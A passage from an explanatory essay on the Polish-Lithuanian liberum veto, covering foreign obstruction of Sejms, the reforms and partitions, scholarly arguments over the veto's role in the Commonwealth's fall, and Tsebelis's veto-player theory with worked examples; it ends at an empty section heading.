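France joined in breaking Sejms in 1729, because it calculated that a paralysed Poland was more likely to elect its candidate, Stanisław Leszczyński, when Augustus died. A new Russian envoy, Sergey Dolgoruky, Grigory's son, initiated the breaking of that year's Sejm over the distribution of the hetmans' offices. The Sejm of 1730 failed over the same question, when the Potocki family opposed the king's plan to make Stanisław Poniatowski, the father of the future king, grand hetman. Perłakowski writes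 that Russian, French and Austrian diplomats all supported the Potockis. Kosińska thinks Austria apparently never took an active part in breaking Sejms and merely welcomed the result. In 1732 the Russian envoy had orders to raise a confederation in Lithuania if he could not stop the Sejm. By then all the interested powers, including some on bad terms with one another, agreed that nothing should change in Poland until the king was dead.

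### Neighbours become guardians of the veto

Breaking Sejms one at a time was laborious, and the next session might always succeed, so Russia and Prussia also agreed to protect the rule that made Sejms easy to break. In 1720 they pledged by treaty to keep the Commonwealth's constitution unchanged, and they renewed the pledge in 1726, 1729, 1730, 1732, 1740 and 1764. Kosińska describes Prussia as the junior partner, which supplied money and helped to hide Russia's role.

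This makes it hard to say who wrecked particular sessions. The Sejm of 1744 was supposed to enlarge the army, and its supporters hoped it would also lead to an alliance with Russia. Historians long disagreed about why it failed. Perłakowski calls some of their explanations outright improbable and names Russia as the cause. Kosińska's account suggests why the evidence misled people. Russia did not openly oppose a larger army. It watched and kept its own agents in reserve while Poles did the obstructing, with Prussian and, if possible, French money.

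The reformers could have escaped the veto by holding a Sejm as a confederation. Zielińska points out in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* that when they considered this in the 1740s, the neighbours threatened war. The Commonwealth's army was too small to risk testing whether the threat was real, and the Commonwealth could not enlarge it without a working Sejm.

Some Poles asked for this protection themselves. When the Czartoryski family broke up the Sejm of 1754, the family warned Russia and Britain that the king was violating the constitution and called on them to intervene. It appealed to a Russian guarantee of the constitution supposedly dating from 1717, but no such guarantee existed until 1768.

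### The reforms of 1764–1766

Augustus III died in October 1763. The Czartoryskis, who again supported reform, took control with Russian backing and held the next Sejm as a confederation. On 16 May 1764 Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged it to abolish the veto. He argued that majority voting was the old Polish practice and survived in the courts, the Senate and some sejmiks. He said the Sejm had also used it until the Commonwealth began choosing kings from foreign families. Nobles then feared that such a king would buy the majority with vacant offices, and they began to tolerate deputies who broke up Sejms, although no law had ever allowed this.

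Zielińska corrects his history by pointing out that the Sejm had never decided by majority and was already aiming at general agreement in the early sixteenth century. But she takes the fear of a corrupt majority seriously. After 1652 nobles justified the veto by saying that the one objector might be the only man the king had not bribed. The argument has some force against a king, who had hundreds of offices and estates to distribute and usually wanted the Sejm to pass something, but it fails against a neighbour who wanted the Sejm to pass nothing, because he needed to bribe only one deputy each time.

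The Sejm of 1764 limited the veto without abolishing it. It let proposals from a new treasury commission pass by majority, under the procedure of the courts, and no longer made deputies swear to follow their instructions. Kosińska thinks the reformers got this past Russia by a trick, which worked because the long-serving ambassador, Herman Karl Keyserling, was ill and his successor, Nikolai Repnin, was inexperienced. When the reformers tried to extend majority voting to taxes and the army in 1766, Repnin and the Prussian envoy threatened war, and the Sejm confirmed that both subjects required unanimity.

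### The Cardinal Laws of 1768

Catherine II of Russia also wanted political rights for the Commonwealth's religious dissenters, which the Sejm had refused to grant. In 1767 Repnin sponsored a confederation of discontented nobles at Radom, brought troops to Warsaw, and had leading opponents, including senators, seized and taken to Russia. The Sejm then handed its work to a delegation that negotiated with him. The resulting laws of 1768 sorted public business into three classes.

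| Class | Rule for changing anything | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal Laws | No change, even by unanimous vote | Free election of kings, the liberum veto itself, the privileged position of the Catholic Church, the union with Lithuania, the nobles' exclusive rights to land and office and their power over their peasants |
| Matters of state | Unanimity | Raising taxes, enlarging the army, war and peace, treaties, the coinage, new offices and the powers of existing ones, ennoblement and naturalisation, the organisation of the courts, the procedure of Sejms and sejmiks, the general levy of nobles |
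| Economic matters | Majority | Routine financial and administrative business |

One deputy could no longer stop ordinary administration, which was a real improvement. But every change the Commonwealth needed to become independent of Russia either required unanimity or was forbidden. A treaty of the same year made Russia the guarantor of this arrangement. This gave the empress something close to a veto under the Polish constitution, and she had an army to enforce it.

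A confederated Sejm passed these laws protecting the veto. Russia had no objection to majority rule when it wanted a decision.

### Two partitions by majority

In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take nearly a third of the Commonwealth's territory, and they wanted a Sejm to ratify this. A single honest deputy could have blocked an ordinary Sejm, so in 1773 they had this one meet as a confederation, where the veto did not apply, under Adam Poniński, whom they were paying. The deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the confederation from forming and the Sejm from appointing a delegation to approve the partition. Kosińska thinks this was perhaps the only time in the Sejm's history that someone tried to use the veto as its defenders had always imagined, as one honest man against bribed or frightened colleagues. Russia, which had made itself the veto's defender, demanded that the Sejm ignore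 him and threatened to abolish the state if it did not. The Sejm ratified the partition that autumn.

The reformers' best opportunity came when Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire. The Sejm that met in 1788 formed a confederation, threw off the Russian guarantee and allied itself with Prussia. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that made majority voting the general rule and abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. By the following spring Russia had made peace with the Ottomans. Polish opponents of the constitution, working with the Russian court, proclaimed a confederation at Targowica, and Russian troops invaded to support it. Prussia did not defend its ally, and in January 1793 it agreed with Russia on a second partition.

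This partition too needed a Sejm, which met at Grodno in June 1793, again as a confederation. Under majority rule a single bribed deputy could no longer stop a Sejm, but this gave little protection once a foreign court could threaten all the deputies at once. The Russian ambassador, Jacob Sievers, surrounded the castle with troops. The deputies gave way to Russia's demands in the summer but held out against Prussia's. On 23 September Sievers had four of the most stubborn deputies arrested and let nobody leave the chamber, and the rest refused to speak.

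Zielińska describes how deputies in the sixteenth-century Sejm who could not be persuaded often kept silent so as not to block their colleagues, and the chamber counted their silence as agreement. The deputies at Grodno could refuse only by staying silent. They sat without speaking until early the next morning, when the marshal asked three times whether they would authorise the treaty with Prussia. Nobody answered, and he declared the motion carried unanimously.

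## Whether the veto ruined the Commonwealth

The Sejms that ratified the first two partitions were confederated, so the veto did not apply. Those who blame the veto for the Commonwealth's fall therefore have to argue that it did its damage earlier, by keeping the state too weak to resist its neighbours, which is the standard view. In a 2007 comment at Econlib, a reader named Barkley Rosser wrote that pretty much everybody agrees the veto was behind Poland's defeat and partition. The article *The Liberum Veto: A History and a Warning* argues that unanimity rules could destroy the European Union and NATO in the same way.

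There is much better evidence that the veto weakened the Commonwealth than that the Commonwealth would have survived without it.

### Rye prices and a working Sejm

The most careful measurement is Malinowski's (2018) study of the grain trade, *Economic consequences of state failure*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2019. He asks whether an active Sejm made trade between Polish cities cheaper, and he measures this by the gap in rye prices between two cities. If rye is much more expensive in one of them, merchants can profit by carrying it there until the gap is no bigger than the cost of transport, tolls and other trading expenses. A shrinking gap therefore suggests that trade has become cheaper.

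The data cover 1505 to 1772 and include all fifteen pairs of six cities: Gdańsk, Königsberg, Warsaw, Kraków, Lublin and Lviv. For comparison, Malinowski uses four cities in the Holy Roman Empire (Augsburg, Munich, Leipzig and Breslau) that had a similar climate but were outside the Sejm's authority.

He measures the Sejm's activity by the number of days it sat each year in sessions that ended with laws, and by an index of its regulatory output, which he built by reading its published acts. A year scores one point for each of eight areas that a new nationwide law regulated: taxes, tolls, trade infrastructure, weights and measures, access to trade, the currency, contracts and the courts. The highest score in any year is seven. The two measures have a correlation of 0.52.

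A failed Sejm could plausibly affect trade because the king could not legislate by decree. Each successful Sejm set general tax rates. When a Sejm failed, the king had to ask each sejmik separately for taxes, and neighbouring districts could end up with different rates. The commissioners who enforced the rules on tolls worked only while the Sejm sat, so a broken session gave landlords more freedom to charge illegal tolls.

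Malinowski runs three kinds of regression. The first compares Polish and imperial price gaps before 1660 and after 1669. Between those dates, the Sejm came to accept the lone veto, while the Imperial Diet began to sit permanently. The second relates each year's price gap to the Sejm's activity in the year before. The third does the same for year-on-year changes in the gap, so a slow drift in both series cannot produce a false correlation. The full versions control for war deaths, temperature, wages, interest rates and the general price level.

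All three give the same result. After the 1660s, Polish price gaps were wider relative to the imperial ones. Each extra day of a completed session was associated with a gap about 0.7 per cent smaller the following year. Malinowski multiplies this by the fifty days of an average completed session and gets about 35 per cent, though compounding the daily figure gives closer to 30. Each extra area that a session regulated was associated with a fall of 6 to 9 per cent, or 18 to 27 per cent for an average session, which regulated three. The Sejm's activity had no such relation to prices in the imperial cities. The result holds when he uses only years of peace and when he leaves out each city pair in turn. Of the eight kinds of law, those on uniform taxes and standard measures were most consistently associated with smaller gaps.

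The causation could run the other way if bad harvests or poor trade led deputies to break up Sejms. Malinowski finds no sign of this. Sessions broke up both when rye was cheap and when it was expensive, and neither the price of rye nor the price gap between cities predicts a veto. Vetoes did become more likely later in a king's reign, which he measures on a scale from 0 at the king's election to 100 at his death. He argues that the veto grew out of a dispute over whether to elect a king's successor during his lifetime, and that the dispute revived whenever an election approached. Foreign courts also had reasons for wanting Sejms broken up that had little to do with the price of rye.

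This answers the simplest objection, but a common cause is still possible. Sejms tended to succeed when the king and the leading magnates were on good terms, which may also have kept the roads safe and private tolls low without any new law. Malinowski uses the stage of the reign to try to isolate the effect of the Sejm's activity. But an ageing king may have had less control over officials and landlords regardless of what the Sejm did, so the method does not fully separate the Sejm's effect from the king's.

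The comparison across the 1660s has a more obvious weakness, because the Commonwealth had just been through a Cossack rising, a war with Russia and a Swedish invasion. Whatever the Sejm did, the towns would have taken a long time to recover, and a count of each year's war deaths does not measure lasting damage. The year-to-year results are more convincing, especially those from peacetime. But even these measure the harm from any Sejm that passed nothing, whether a lone deputy, a faction or the king's illness had stopped it.

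High rye prices in Lviv also don't by themselves explain how Russian troops came to be in Warsaw. Malinowski claims only that an active Sejm was "positively associated" with more integrated markets, and that this might partly explain why some parliamentary states prospered and others did not. His figures on government revenue bear more directly on the Commonwealth's survival. After the sixteenth century, the Polish central government fell behind other European states in revenue and also collected less than it had before. With shrinking revenue, it could hardly keep up with neighbours who were building large armies.

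### Did the veto keep the peace?

The most developed modern case for the veto is the economist Dalibor Roháč's *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008). He argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while much of Europe was fighting over religion. He thinks there were religious reasons to prefer it to a looser rule even after 1652. He makes an exception for defence, especially in emergencies, but doubts that the veto alone could have brought down the state.

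*Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2023) gives this sort of argument some formal support. It models a council of a king and at least two other members. In each round, any member can fight the king for the throne, and the winner can seize the property of others unless enough of the council votes against it. If seizure requires less than unanimous consent, the king can always rob at least one member, and no king can credibly promise to spare anyone. Where the spoils are large enough, it can then be worthwhile for every member to fight for the throne in every round. If each member can veto the seizure of his own property, the throne is no longer worth fighting for. Li and colleagues do not claim that war must break out under other rules, and in a more cohesive elite a sufficiently independent court can have the same effect as the veto.

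In the model, a member can veto only persecution, not taxes or army pay, so the model supports a much narrower right than the one Polish deputies had. The Polish crown also remained worth fighting for, because the king had hundreds of offices and estates to give away, and nobles did fight civil wars in 1715–16 and again in the 1730s, when the veto was at its strongest.

Roháč's religious argument fits the dates poorly. Toleration rested on the Warsaw Confederation of 1573, a pact that every later king had to uphold. Charles Keenan, in a chapter of Lepri and Facca's *Polish Culture in the Renaissance*, writes that Poland was one of the most tolerant countries in Europe until about 1600 and then became a bastion of the Counter-Reformation. So toleration was already in decline when deputies began to accept the lone veto. In 1658, six years after Siciński's protest, the Sejm ordered the Polish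 Brethren, who rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave. The best example in Roháč's favour is the Orthodox deputies who won their law in 1638 by threatening to block the session. But they acted as a group and stayed to bargain, under the older custom of general consent. If he means that custom, he has a good case, but it does not extend to one man's right to void a whole session's laws.

Mark Koyama and Noel Johnson hold nearly the opposite theory of toleration. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduces their theory and lists Roháč among the invited respondents. In their view, strong states could allow religious liberty because they could rely on contracts and the rule of law, and needed a shared faith less to hold people together. If they are right, a rule that weakened the state would eventually have made minorities less safe.

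The veto's defenders also credit it with restraining kings. Catherine McKenna's dissertation, *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012), finds that in the 1660s and early 1670s its users saw it as a weapon against a king who wanted to change the constitution illegally. Their opponents quickly took it up for selfish ends, and gridlock followed. But Polish kings already needed the Sejm's consent to legislate or raise new taxes, and a majority of nobles could have gone on refusing them without the veto. The veto added protection only where the king had won over the majority.

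Mindaugas Šapoka writes in *Liberum veto* (ldkistorija.lt) that King John Casimir, whose reforms the republicans feared, supported establishing the veto because he could use it against hostile Sejms.

In the abstract of his second article on the subject, *It is by unrule that Poland stands* (2008), Roháč says that critics give the veto too much weight, but he accepts that the Commonwealth failed to resist outside threats. He concedes that there is still no satisfactory answer to how a political order that protects liberty at home can also defend itself abroad.

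### Two centuries of power

Calhoun says that Poland kept its unanimity rule for more than two centuries, including the period of its greatest power, and takes this as proof that the principle is workable. Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage in *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule*, was reminded of maps that show an enormous Poland, including one for 1648.

That map predates Siciński's protest by four years. The elective republic did last more than two centuries, from 1573 to 1795, but only 95 years passed between the first true liberum veto, in 1669, and the first legal limits on it, in 1764. During those years the Commonwealth showed little of the power Calhoun had in mind, apart from Jan III's part in the relief of Vienna in 1683. Its long period of success came earlier, under a custom of general consent that let the chamber override an unreasonable objector.

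The Commonwealth's survival is also weak evidence of its strength, because for much of the eighteenth century Russia and Prussia preferred a large, harmless neighbour to the risk of a war over its territory.

Calhoun blamed the Commonwealth's fall on foreign intrigue at royal elections, where he believed every noble present had a veto. Šapoka says the assemblies between two reigns were confederated and chose the king by majority. If so, foreign intrigue at elections was a serious problem, but the veto did not make it possible.

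### What the sejmiks could replace

Šapoka himself gives a different reason not to exaggerate the veto's importance. When a Sejm broke up, the sejmiks took over legislation and made the most necessary decisions, which he calls an efficient way of neutralising the damage. He adds that even a successful Sejm settled little, because nobody could be sure that the sejmiks would approve its laws or that the nobles would carry them out.

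This is a fair correction to the idea that government stopped. Courts still sat, and districts raised taxes and ran their own affairs. But there were 74 sejmiks by 1600, and together they could not decide the size of the army, keep a single currency sound or make a treaty. Local magnates dominated most of them, so power passed to the people a central parliament might have restrained. The wider price gaps that Malinowski found are roughly what one would expect of a country that still had government in every district but much less coordination between districts.

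### Older weaknesses and stronger neighbours

Several of the Commonwealth's problems were older than the veto. Weak taxation goes back to 1355 and 1374, when kings promised the nobility not to levy new taxes without its consent. Permanent taxes stayed very small, so the state had to keep asking for money. Royal elections, which began in 1573, gave foreign courts regular chances to interfere and left each king with little assurance that his son would succeed him.

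War did enormous harm in the mid-seventeenth century. Roháč cites studies in which the Polish economy grew fairly steadily between wars and invasions but suffered massive setbacks during them. He also cites wage data as evidence that the country was not ruined. Wages in Kraków bought more rye than wages in Amsterdam, and town labourers lived better than those in Milan or Florence. The wage data leave out the serfs, who were far more numerous, but the evidence still suggests that war explains much of the economic decline that people blame on the constitution.

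The magnates had gained from the Sejm's weakness, and many of them did not want it to recover. The Acton Institute (2018), drawing lessons for today's West, lists cronyism, a disengaged elite, the erosion of the rule of law and endless wars among the Commonwealth's troubles. These troubles suggest that an uncorrupted nobility might have done less damage with the same veto.

The Commonwealth also bordered three strong monarchies, Russia, Prussia and Austria. Even a well-run state of its size might have lost to the three acting together, whatever its voting rule.

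Fixing most of these problems was up to the Sejm, which would have had to vote permanent taxes, enlarge the army, change how kings came to the throne and curb the magnates. The veto gave anyone who benefited from these weaknesses an easy way to block reform, though it created none of them.

### Cause or tool

Much of the literature blames the people who used the veto. According to the publisher's description of McKenna's *Liberty's Double-Edged Sword*, political leaders brought the republic down by cynically exploiting liberties they should have defended. Krzywoszyński, in *The Polish Nobles' Democracy*, likewise blames the fall on the abuse of certain institutions. Šapoka observes that an objector could not hold out without a powerful backer. The chamber could fail to hear a deputy of little standing, and Šapoka adds that it paid more attention to a deputy from Vilnius, who sat at the front,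 than to one from Minsk, who sat at the back.

So the veto was clearly a tool, but it made sabotage easier and therefore more common. Without it, a magnate or an ambassador who wanted to stop a tax would have had to win over half the chamber or prolong the debates until time ran out, and both took more people and effort. Russia and Prussia also threatened war to protect the veto, which they would hardly have done if it made no difference.

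Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. He thinks a stronger Sejm would have restricted the king further and made the country even more decentralised. That might have happened in the 1660s, but the later evidence is against him. The settlement of 1717 gave the army a permanent budget and curbed the sejmiks. The nobles also chose a stronger government in the confederated Sejm that met in 1788, when they had majority rule and a few years without Russian interference. They voted for an army of 100,000 men and a tax on noble land, and their constitution of 1791 made the throne hereditary.

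The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia invaded a year later, too soon for the change to save the state. It is harder to say what would have happened if the reforms of the 1740s had passed. Thirty years of regular taxes and a larger army might have deterred partition, or they might have alarmed Russia into invading sooner. No study of prices or sessions can settle that. In *Liberty and Citizenry in the Polish‑Lithuanian Commonwealth*, Łazarski (2023) remarks that Polish historians are always arguing about the Commonwealth and usually stress its faults, which he finds natural given how it ended. The veto seems to have contributed to the fall by blocking reforms while there was still time to make them, but nobody knows whether those reforms would have been enough.

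### Why the Dutch Republic could act

The Dutch Republic also required unanimity on its most important decisions, and it became one of the great powers of the seventeenth century. Each of its seven provinces had one vote in the States General. The Union of Utrecht, their founding alliance of 1579, required all seven to agree on war, peace and general taxes. Their delegates, like Polish deputies, had to follow instructions and consult the assemblies that sent them.

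However, the right to refuse belonged to a province, and no delegate could exercise it alone. To block a measure, a foreign ambassador had to win over a provincial assembly, which was harder and more public than paying one man. Well over seven people could still obstruct a measure, because the assemblies had their own customs of consent. In Holland, the towns and the nobility tried to agree on major questions, and Amsterdam was very hard to overrule.

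A refusal also did less damage in the Dutch Republic. The States General met almost continuously, so its work could not all fail on the last night of a session, and one province's objection to a tax did not void the year's other business. Each province collected its own taxes and paid a fixed share of the common budget. Holland's share was about 58 per cent, so its leaders could press the others to agree and keep much of the war effort going when they hesitated.

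The Dutch sometimes ignored the rule, as in 1648, when the other provinces made peace with Spain despite Zeeland's opposition. The old Sejm had treated unreasonable objectors in a similar way, but the Poles gave this up after 1652. The people who controlled the Dutch votes also had strong reasons to avoid a stoppage. Merchants needed a navy to protect their ships, and many of them had lent money to the state. But a Polish magnate with his own estates, troops and courts could do without a central government for years.

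The Dutch system also had serious faults. It was slow, it failed to reform its finances in the eighteenth century, and French armies ended the Republic in 1795, the year of the last Polish partition. The Republic also had advantages unrelated to voting, such as enormous commercial wealth and land it could flood against an invader. The comparison still counts against the idea that a unanimity rule alone will ruin a state within a few generations. Much depends on who holds the veto and how much one refusal can destroy.

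### Mably, Rousseau and a smaller veto

Some reformers of the time came to a similar conclusion. In 1770 Michał Wielhorski arrived in Paris as the envoy of the Bar Confederation, a revolt against Russian influence and the king. He asked the philosophers Gabriel Bonnot de Mably and Jean-Jacques Rousseau how to reform the Commonwealth, and then wrote his own book on the subject. Salczyński (2026) compares the three proposals in *Instytucja liberum veto w perspektywie francusko-polskiej*. None of the three men proposed abolishing the veto immediately and completely.

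| Author | Who could object | What the objection could stop | Check on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mably | One thirty-third of the deputies, acting together | The matter under discussion | The objectors must consult their sejmiks |
| Rousseau | A single deputy | Decisions on fundamental points of the constitution | A special tribunal judges the objector |
| Wielhorski | A single deputy | One bill | Only bills that the sejmiks had no chance to discuss |

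Mably thought that every other reform would be useless while the veto survived, because it let any citizen become a despot over the nation. But he knew how attached the nobles were to it, so he tried to make it harmless. In a chamber of about 200, his threshold would have meant six objectors, which amounts to requiring 195 consents. Six deputies cost more to bribe than one and are harder to hide, but a foreign court could have afforded them, and the opposition of 1720 would easily have reached that number. His other change would probably have helped more. An objection could no longer interrupt the Sejm or void what it had already passed, so a deputy could not threaten unrelated laws to get his way.

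He argued that nobles clung to the veto because they feared the crown, and would feel less need of it once the crown had lost its main powers. He hoped the veto, which no law had created, would then fall out of use without a law against it. But weakening the crown had a drawback, because the Commonwealth needed an effective executive as well as an effective parliament.

Wielhorski defended the veto at the Sejm of 1766 and blamed the crisis on the nobles' declining morals. By 1775 he was calling the Sejm "dead" and the veto a chain in the hands of the country's enemies. He pointed out that a Roman tribune could stop an act without dispersing the Senate. Under his plan, a deputy could still object if the Sejm introduced a new law without warning the country, but he could not cancel earlier laws or end the session.

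Rousseau thought the veto was not a bad law in itself, but became the most dangerous abuse once it went beyond its proper limits. He would have kept it for a carefully chosen list of constitutional principles, which the Sejm could repeal only unanimously, as it had adopted them. The Russian settlement of 1768 also divided the Sejm's business into classes, but it kept unanimity for taxes and the army, which Rousseau's scheme would presumably have freed from the veto.

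Rousseau also wanted to make objecting dangerous. He proposed that if one man blocked a nearly unanimous decision, a tribunal of the nation's wisest and most respected men must try him within six months and either sentence him to death without hope of pardon or grant him public honours for life. Salczyński thinks Rousseau probably knew this was impractical, but the idea addresses a real fault. Under the existing rules, a deputy with a strong patron could take money for a veto at little risk to himself.

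Fear of punishment had saved the Sejm of 1718, but the king and most of the chamber were united then. In a divided country, the magnates who had got a deputy to object would have tried to choose his judges, and an honest deputy with a sound objection would have had to risk a death sentence to raise it.

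## Why more veto players make policy harder to change

Mably wanted to require six objectors where one had been enough. How much such a change helps depends on both the number of potential objectors and what they want. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this point, introducing it in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and expanding it into a book, *Veto Players* (2002).

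The theory groups together countries that are usually classified separately. The United States has a president and two parties, while Italy has a prime minister and many parties. In both, several players must agree before a law can change, so Tsebelis expects large changes to be difficult. He counts only one veto player each in Britain and Greece. The liberum veto is the extreme case because it made every deputy a veto player.

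### Counting the players

Tsebelis calls the veto players that a constitution creates institutional, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. Partisan veto players arise from ordinary politics. If three parties form a coalition government and need one another's votes, each can stop a law, even if the constitution gives parties no such power.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) counts veto players in three steps. It first lists the bodies whose consent the constitution requires. Where a stable majority controls one of those bodies, it replaces the body with the parties in that majority. It then removes any player who would accept whatever the others agree on, since that player's consent makes no difference.

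The number of veto players in a parliament can depend heavily on how its parties form majorities. If a parliament has five equal parties and any three may combine on any bill, no party is indispensable, and the parliament is one veto player that decides by majority. If three of the parties form a government and always vote together, each becomes indispensable, and there are three veto players. The government has a reliable majority, but it can agree on fewer changes than the parliament could without a fixed coalition.

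### The winset and the core

Suppose policy is a point on a line, such as the share of national income that a government spends on defence. Each veto player has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, policy does not change.

The core is the set of policies that the players will never all agree to leave. When policies lie on a line and every player has a veto, the core runs from the lowest ideal policy to the highest, because any move from a point in that range takes policy further from some player's ideal. If three players want 2, 5 and 8, the core runs from 2 to 8. If policy stands at 5, the player who wants 2 will block any increase, the player who wants 8 will block any decrease, and the player who wants 5 will block both.

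Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. A fourth player who wants 1 would stretch the core from 1 to 8. A fourth player who wants 4 would change nothing, because he would gain even more than the player at 2 from any increase that player accepted, and would accept any cut that the player at 8 accepted. Tsebelis says that the other players absorb him.

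The same holds when policy has several dimensions. If all the existing players prefer a new policy to the old one, they all lie on the new policy's side of the halfway line between the two. A player positioned among them lies on that side too, so he also prefers the new policy.

The number of veto players alone is a poor guide to how hard policy is to change. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, gives the example of five players who want social spending of 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 per cent of national income. Only the players at 31 and 35 matter, and they are four points apart. Two players who wanted 20 and 40 per cent would block far more changes than these five.

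In France, for example, the president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances makes little difference when he and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. But when President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority had to reintroduce the measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

Many veto players are groups, so their internal divisions matter too. In a council of nine whose members want policies at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, a simple majority can change any policy except 5. If seven of the nine must agree, the council cannot change any policy from 3 to 7, and under unanimity it cannot change any from 1 to 9. The last two ranges would be narrower if the members' preferred policies were closer together, so a group that needs a large majority can change policy more easily when its members think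 alike.

Under simple majority rule, Tsebelis expects divisions within a chamber to make small policy changes easier. When a chamber decides several questions at once, divided members can form many different majorities, and one of them may favour a small change that a united chamber would have refused. He uses this to explain why Congress rejected President Bill Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan but later passed smaller changes.

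A group may also need a larger majority than its rules suggest. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to propose some amendments, so if a third are absent, three-quarters of those present must agree. Similarly, if one of six equal parties votes against everything, a majority requires four of the other five.

### What the proposer gains

The winset shows which changes are possible, but the choice among them often depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer an agenda setter. Suppose the three players still want 2, 5 and 8, but policy stands at 0. They all want an increase, and the player at 2 will accept anything up to 4, which is as far above his ideal as 0 is below it. If he makes the offer, he proposes 2 and gets it. If either of the others makes it, the result is 4. (An indifferent player is assumed to accept.)

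Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature usually has this advantage, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems, the government has it. Each system is therefore named after the side that is weaker in lawmaking. The advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks. If policy stands at 5, the three players cannot agree on any change, so it makes no difference who proposes one.

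### An emergency on the line

Now suppose policy stands at 5 and an emergency raises every player's ideal by the same amount. The table shows what happens. The last column gives the choice of a lone ruler who originally wanted 5.

| Rise in each ideal | What the three now want | Changes all three accept | Result if the lowest player proposes | Result if the middle player proposes | Lone ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
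| 0 | 2, 5, 8 | None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 10 | None | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6, 9, 12 | Above 5, up to 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 8, 11, 14 | Above 5, up to 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

After a rise of 2, all three players want a higher policy than before, and two of them want more than the present 5. But the lowest player wants only 4, so policy cannot move. After a rise of 4, the lowest player wants 6 and will accept anything up to 7, while the lone ruler moves policy to 9.

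Policy cannot change until the emergency raises the players' ideals by more than 3, the distance from the lowest player's original ideal to the status quo. The highest policy that all players will accept then rises by 2 for each further unit, and once the ideals have risen by 6, the middle player can get his ideal policy. So in this model, vetoes do the most harm in moderate emergencies and in the early stages of severe ones.

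A partial response can also make a later one harder. Suppose the players settle on 7 after a rise of 4, and the emergency then worsens until the total rise is 6. The lowest player now wants 8, and since policy stands at 7, he will accept no more than 9. If they had done nothing at first, he would have accepted up to 11.

The example assumes everyone reacts equally to the emergency. If the lowest player does not believe the emergency is real and still wants 2, policy cannot rise above 5 however bad things get. If the emergency brings the players closer together, so that they want 8, 9 and 10, the middle player can get 9 at once. The others might also pay the lowest player to agree, but the model leaves out such payments and the time spent bargaining over them.

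### Commitment against adaptation

The drawback of the lone ruler's freedom is that he can change policy just as easily when there is no emergency. A company deciding whether to build a factory may fear that he will raise its taxes once it has built. Economists have worried about this problem since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott wrote about it in 1977. A promise to leave taxes alone is easier to believe when several veto players would have to agree to break it. Witold Henisz, whose work Tsebelis cites, found that growth and investment were higher where the political system could not easily change the rules.

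Tsebelis treats commitment and inflexibility as two names for the same thing. He refuses to say whether it is good or bad, since that depends on the status quo and the kind of shock. People whose civil rights are secure should want policy to be hard to change, but people ruled by a small minority should not. During the oil shock of the 1970s, countries that imported oil needed to respond quickly, while an oil producer could have benefited from leaving its policy alone.

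Jahn adds that the status quo often shifts without any decision. Veto players can keep the text of a law in place, but unemployment, trade and the age of the population still change, so the same pension law can have very different results twenty years later.

Tsebelis also expects others to step in when veto players cannot act. Judges and officials may make decisions that the legislature has failed to make. A blocked government may resign, and in a presidential system the army may replace the whole regime.

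In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) dispute that a country must choose between commitment and adaptation. They point to Chile, which they consider better than Argentina both at keeping its policies and at adjusting them. They offer two models in which players think about the future.

The first model has three players and two periods. In the first period, those in power choose a policy and decide whether to fix it for the second, for instance by writing it into the constitution. If only two of the three hold power at a time, each player has a one-in-three chance of being excluded in the second period. When the players' preferences differ widely and they expect only small shocks, those in power fix the policy to protect themselves, and the country cannot respond to the next shock. If all three always hold vetoes, nobody fears being excluded, so they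 leave the policy open to change.

This is a good reason to expect frightened politicians to create rigid rules. But when policy is open in the second period, the model assumes that the players settle on the point midway between their ideals, even if the old policy still lies in the core. It therefore leaves out the blockage shown in the table above. The model shows that more vetoes can reduce one kind of rigidity, but not that they reduce rigidity overall.

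The second model has infinitely many rounds. In each round, a shock determines which sector should get the whole budget, but the party that proposes the budget can try to keep the money for itself. If it succeeds, the parties permanently stop cooperating. The proposer must buy the consent of every other veto player to take the money, so more veto players make taking it less profitable and cooperation easier to sustain. While the parties cooperate, policy follows the shocks and does not change merely because a different party is proposing.

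If anyone refuses a proposal in this model, every party gets nothing for that round, so nobody benefits from deadlock. Calhoun's claim that the fear of paralysis would produce agreement depends on the same condition. The result is much less reassuring when one veto player is comfortable with the status quo.

Tommasi and colleagues also compared countries, using three common measures of veto players and expert ratings of how well governments adapt. In samples of about 130 to 145 countries, governments facing more constraints received higher ratings for adaptability, even after accounting for income, region and legal tradition. The researchers also found no evidence that governments with more veto players were worse at adjusting their spending to economic conditions.

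These results are evidence against a simple rule that more vetoes mean less adaptation. However, the measures of veto players partly reflect whether a country has any effective checks on its rulers, and countries with such checks may be better governed in other ways. The measures also contain little information about how far apart the players' preferred policies are, and the result for policies on a line depends mainly on that distance.

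Other research gives more specific reasons why vetoes need not prevent reform. Tommasi and colleagues cite Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky, who argue that extra veto players can help reform by blocking the inefficient policies that interest groups lobby or pay for. They also cite Johannes Lindvall's study of employment policy in four European democracies. He argues that a coalition's capacity for reform depends less on how many parties it has than on whether they can commit to a package that compensates the losers.

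### Labour laws, budgets and reforms

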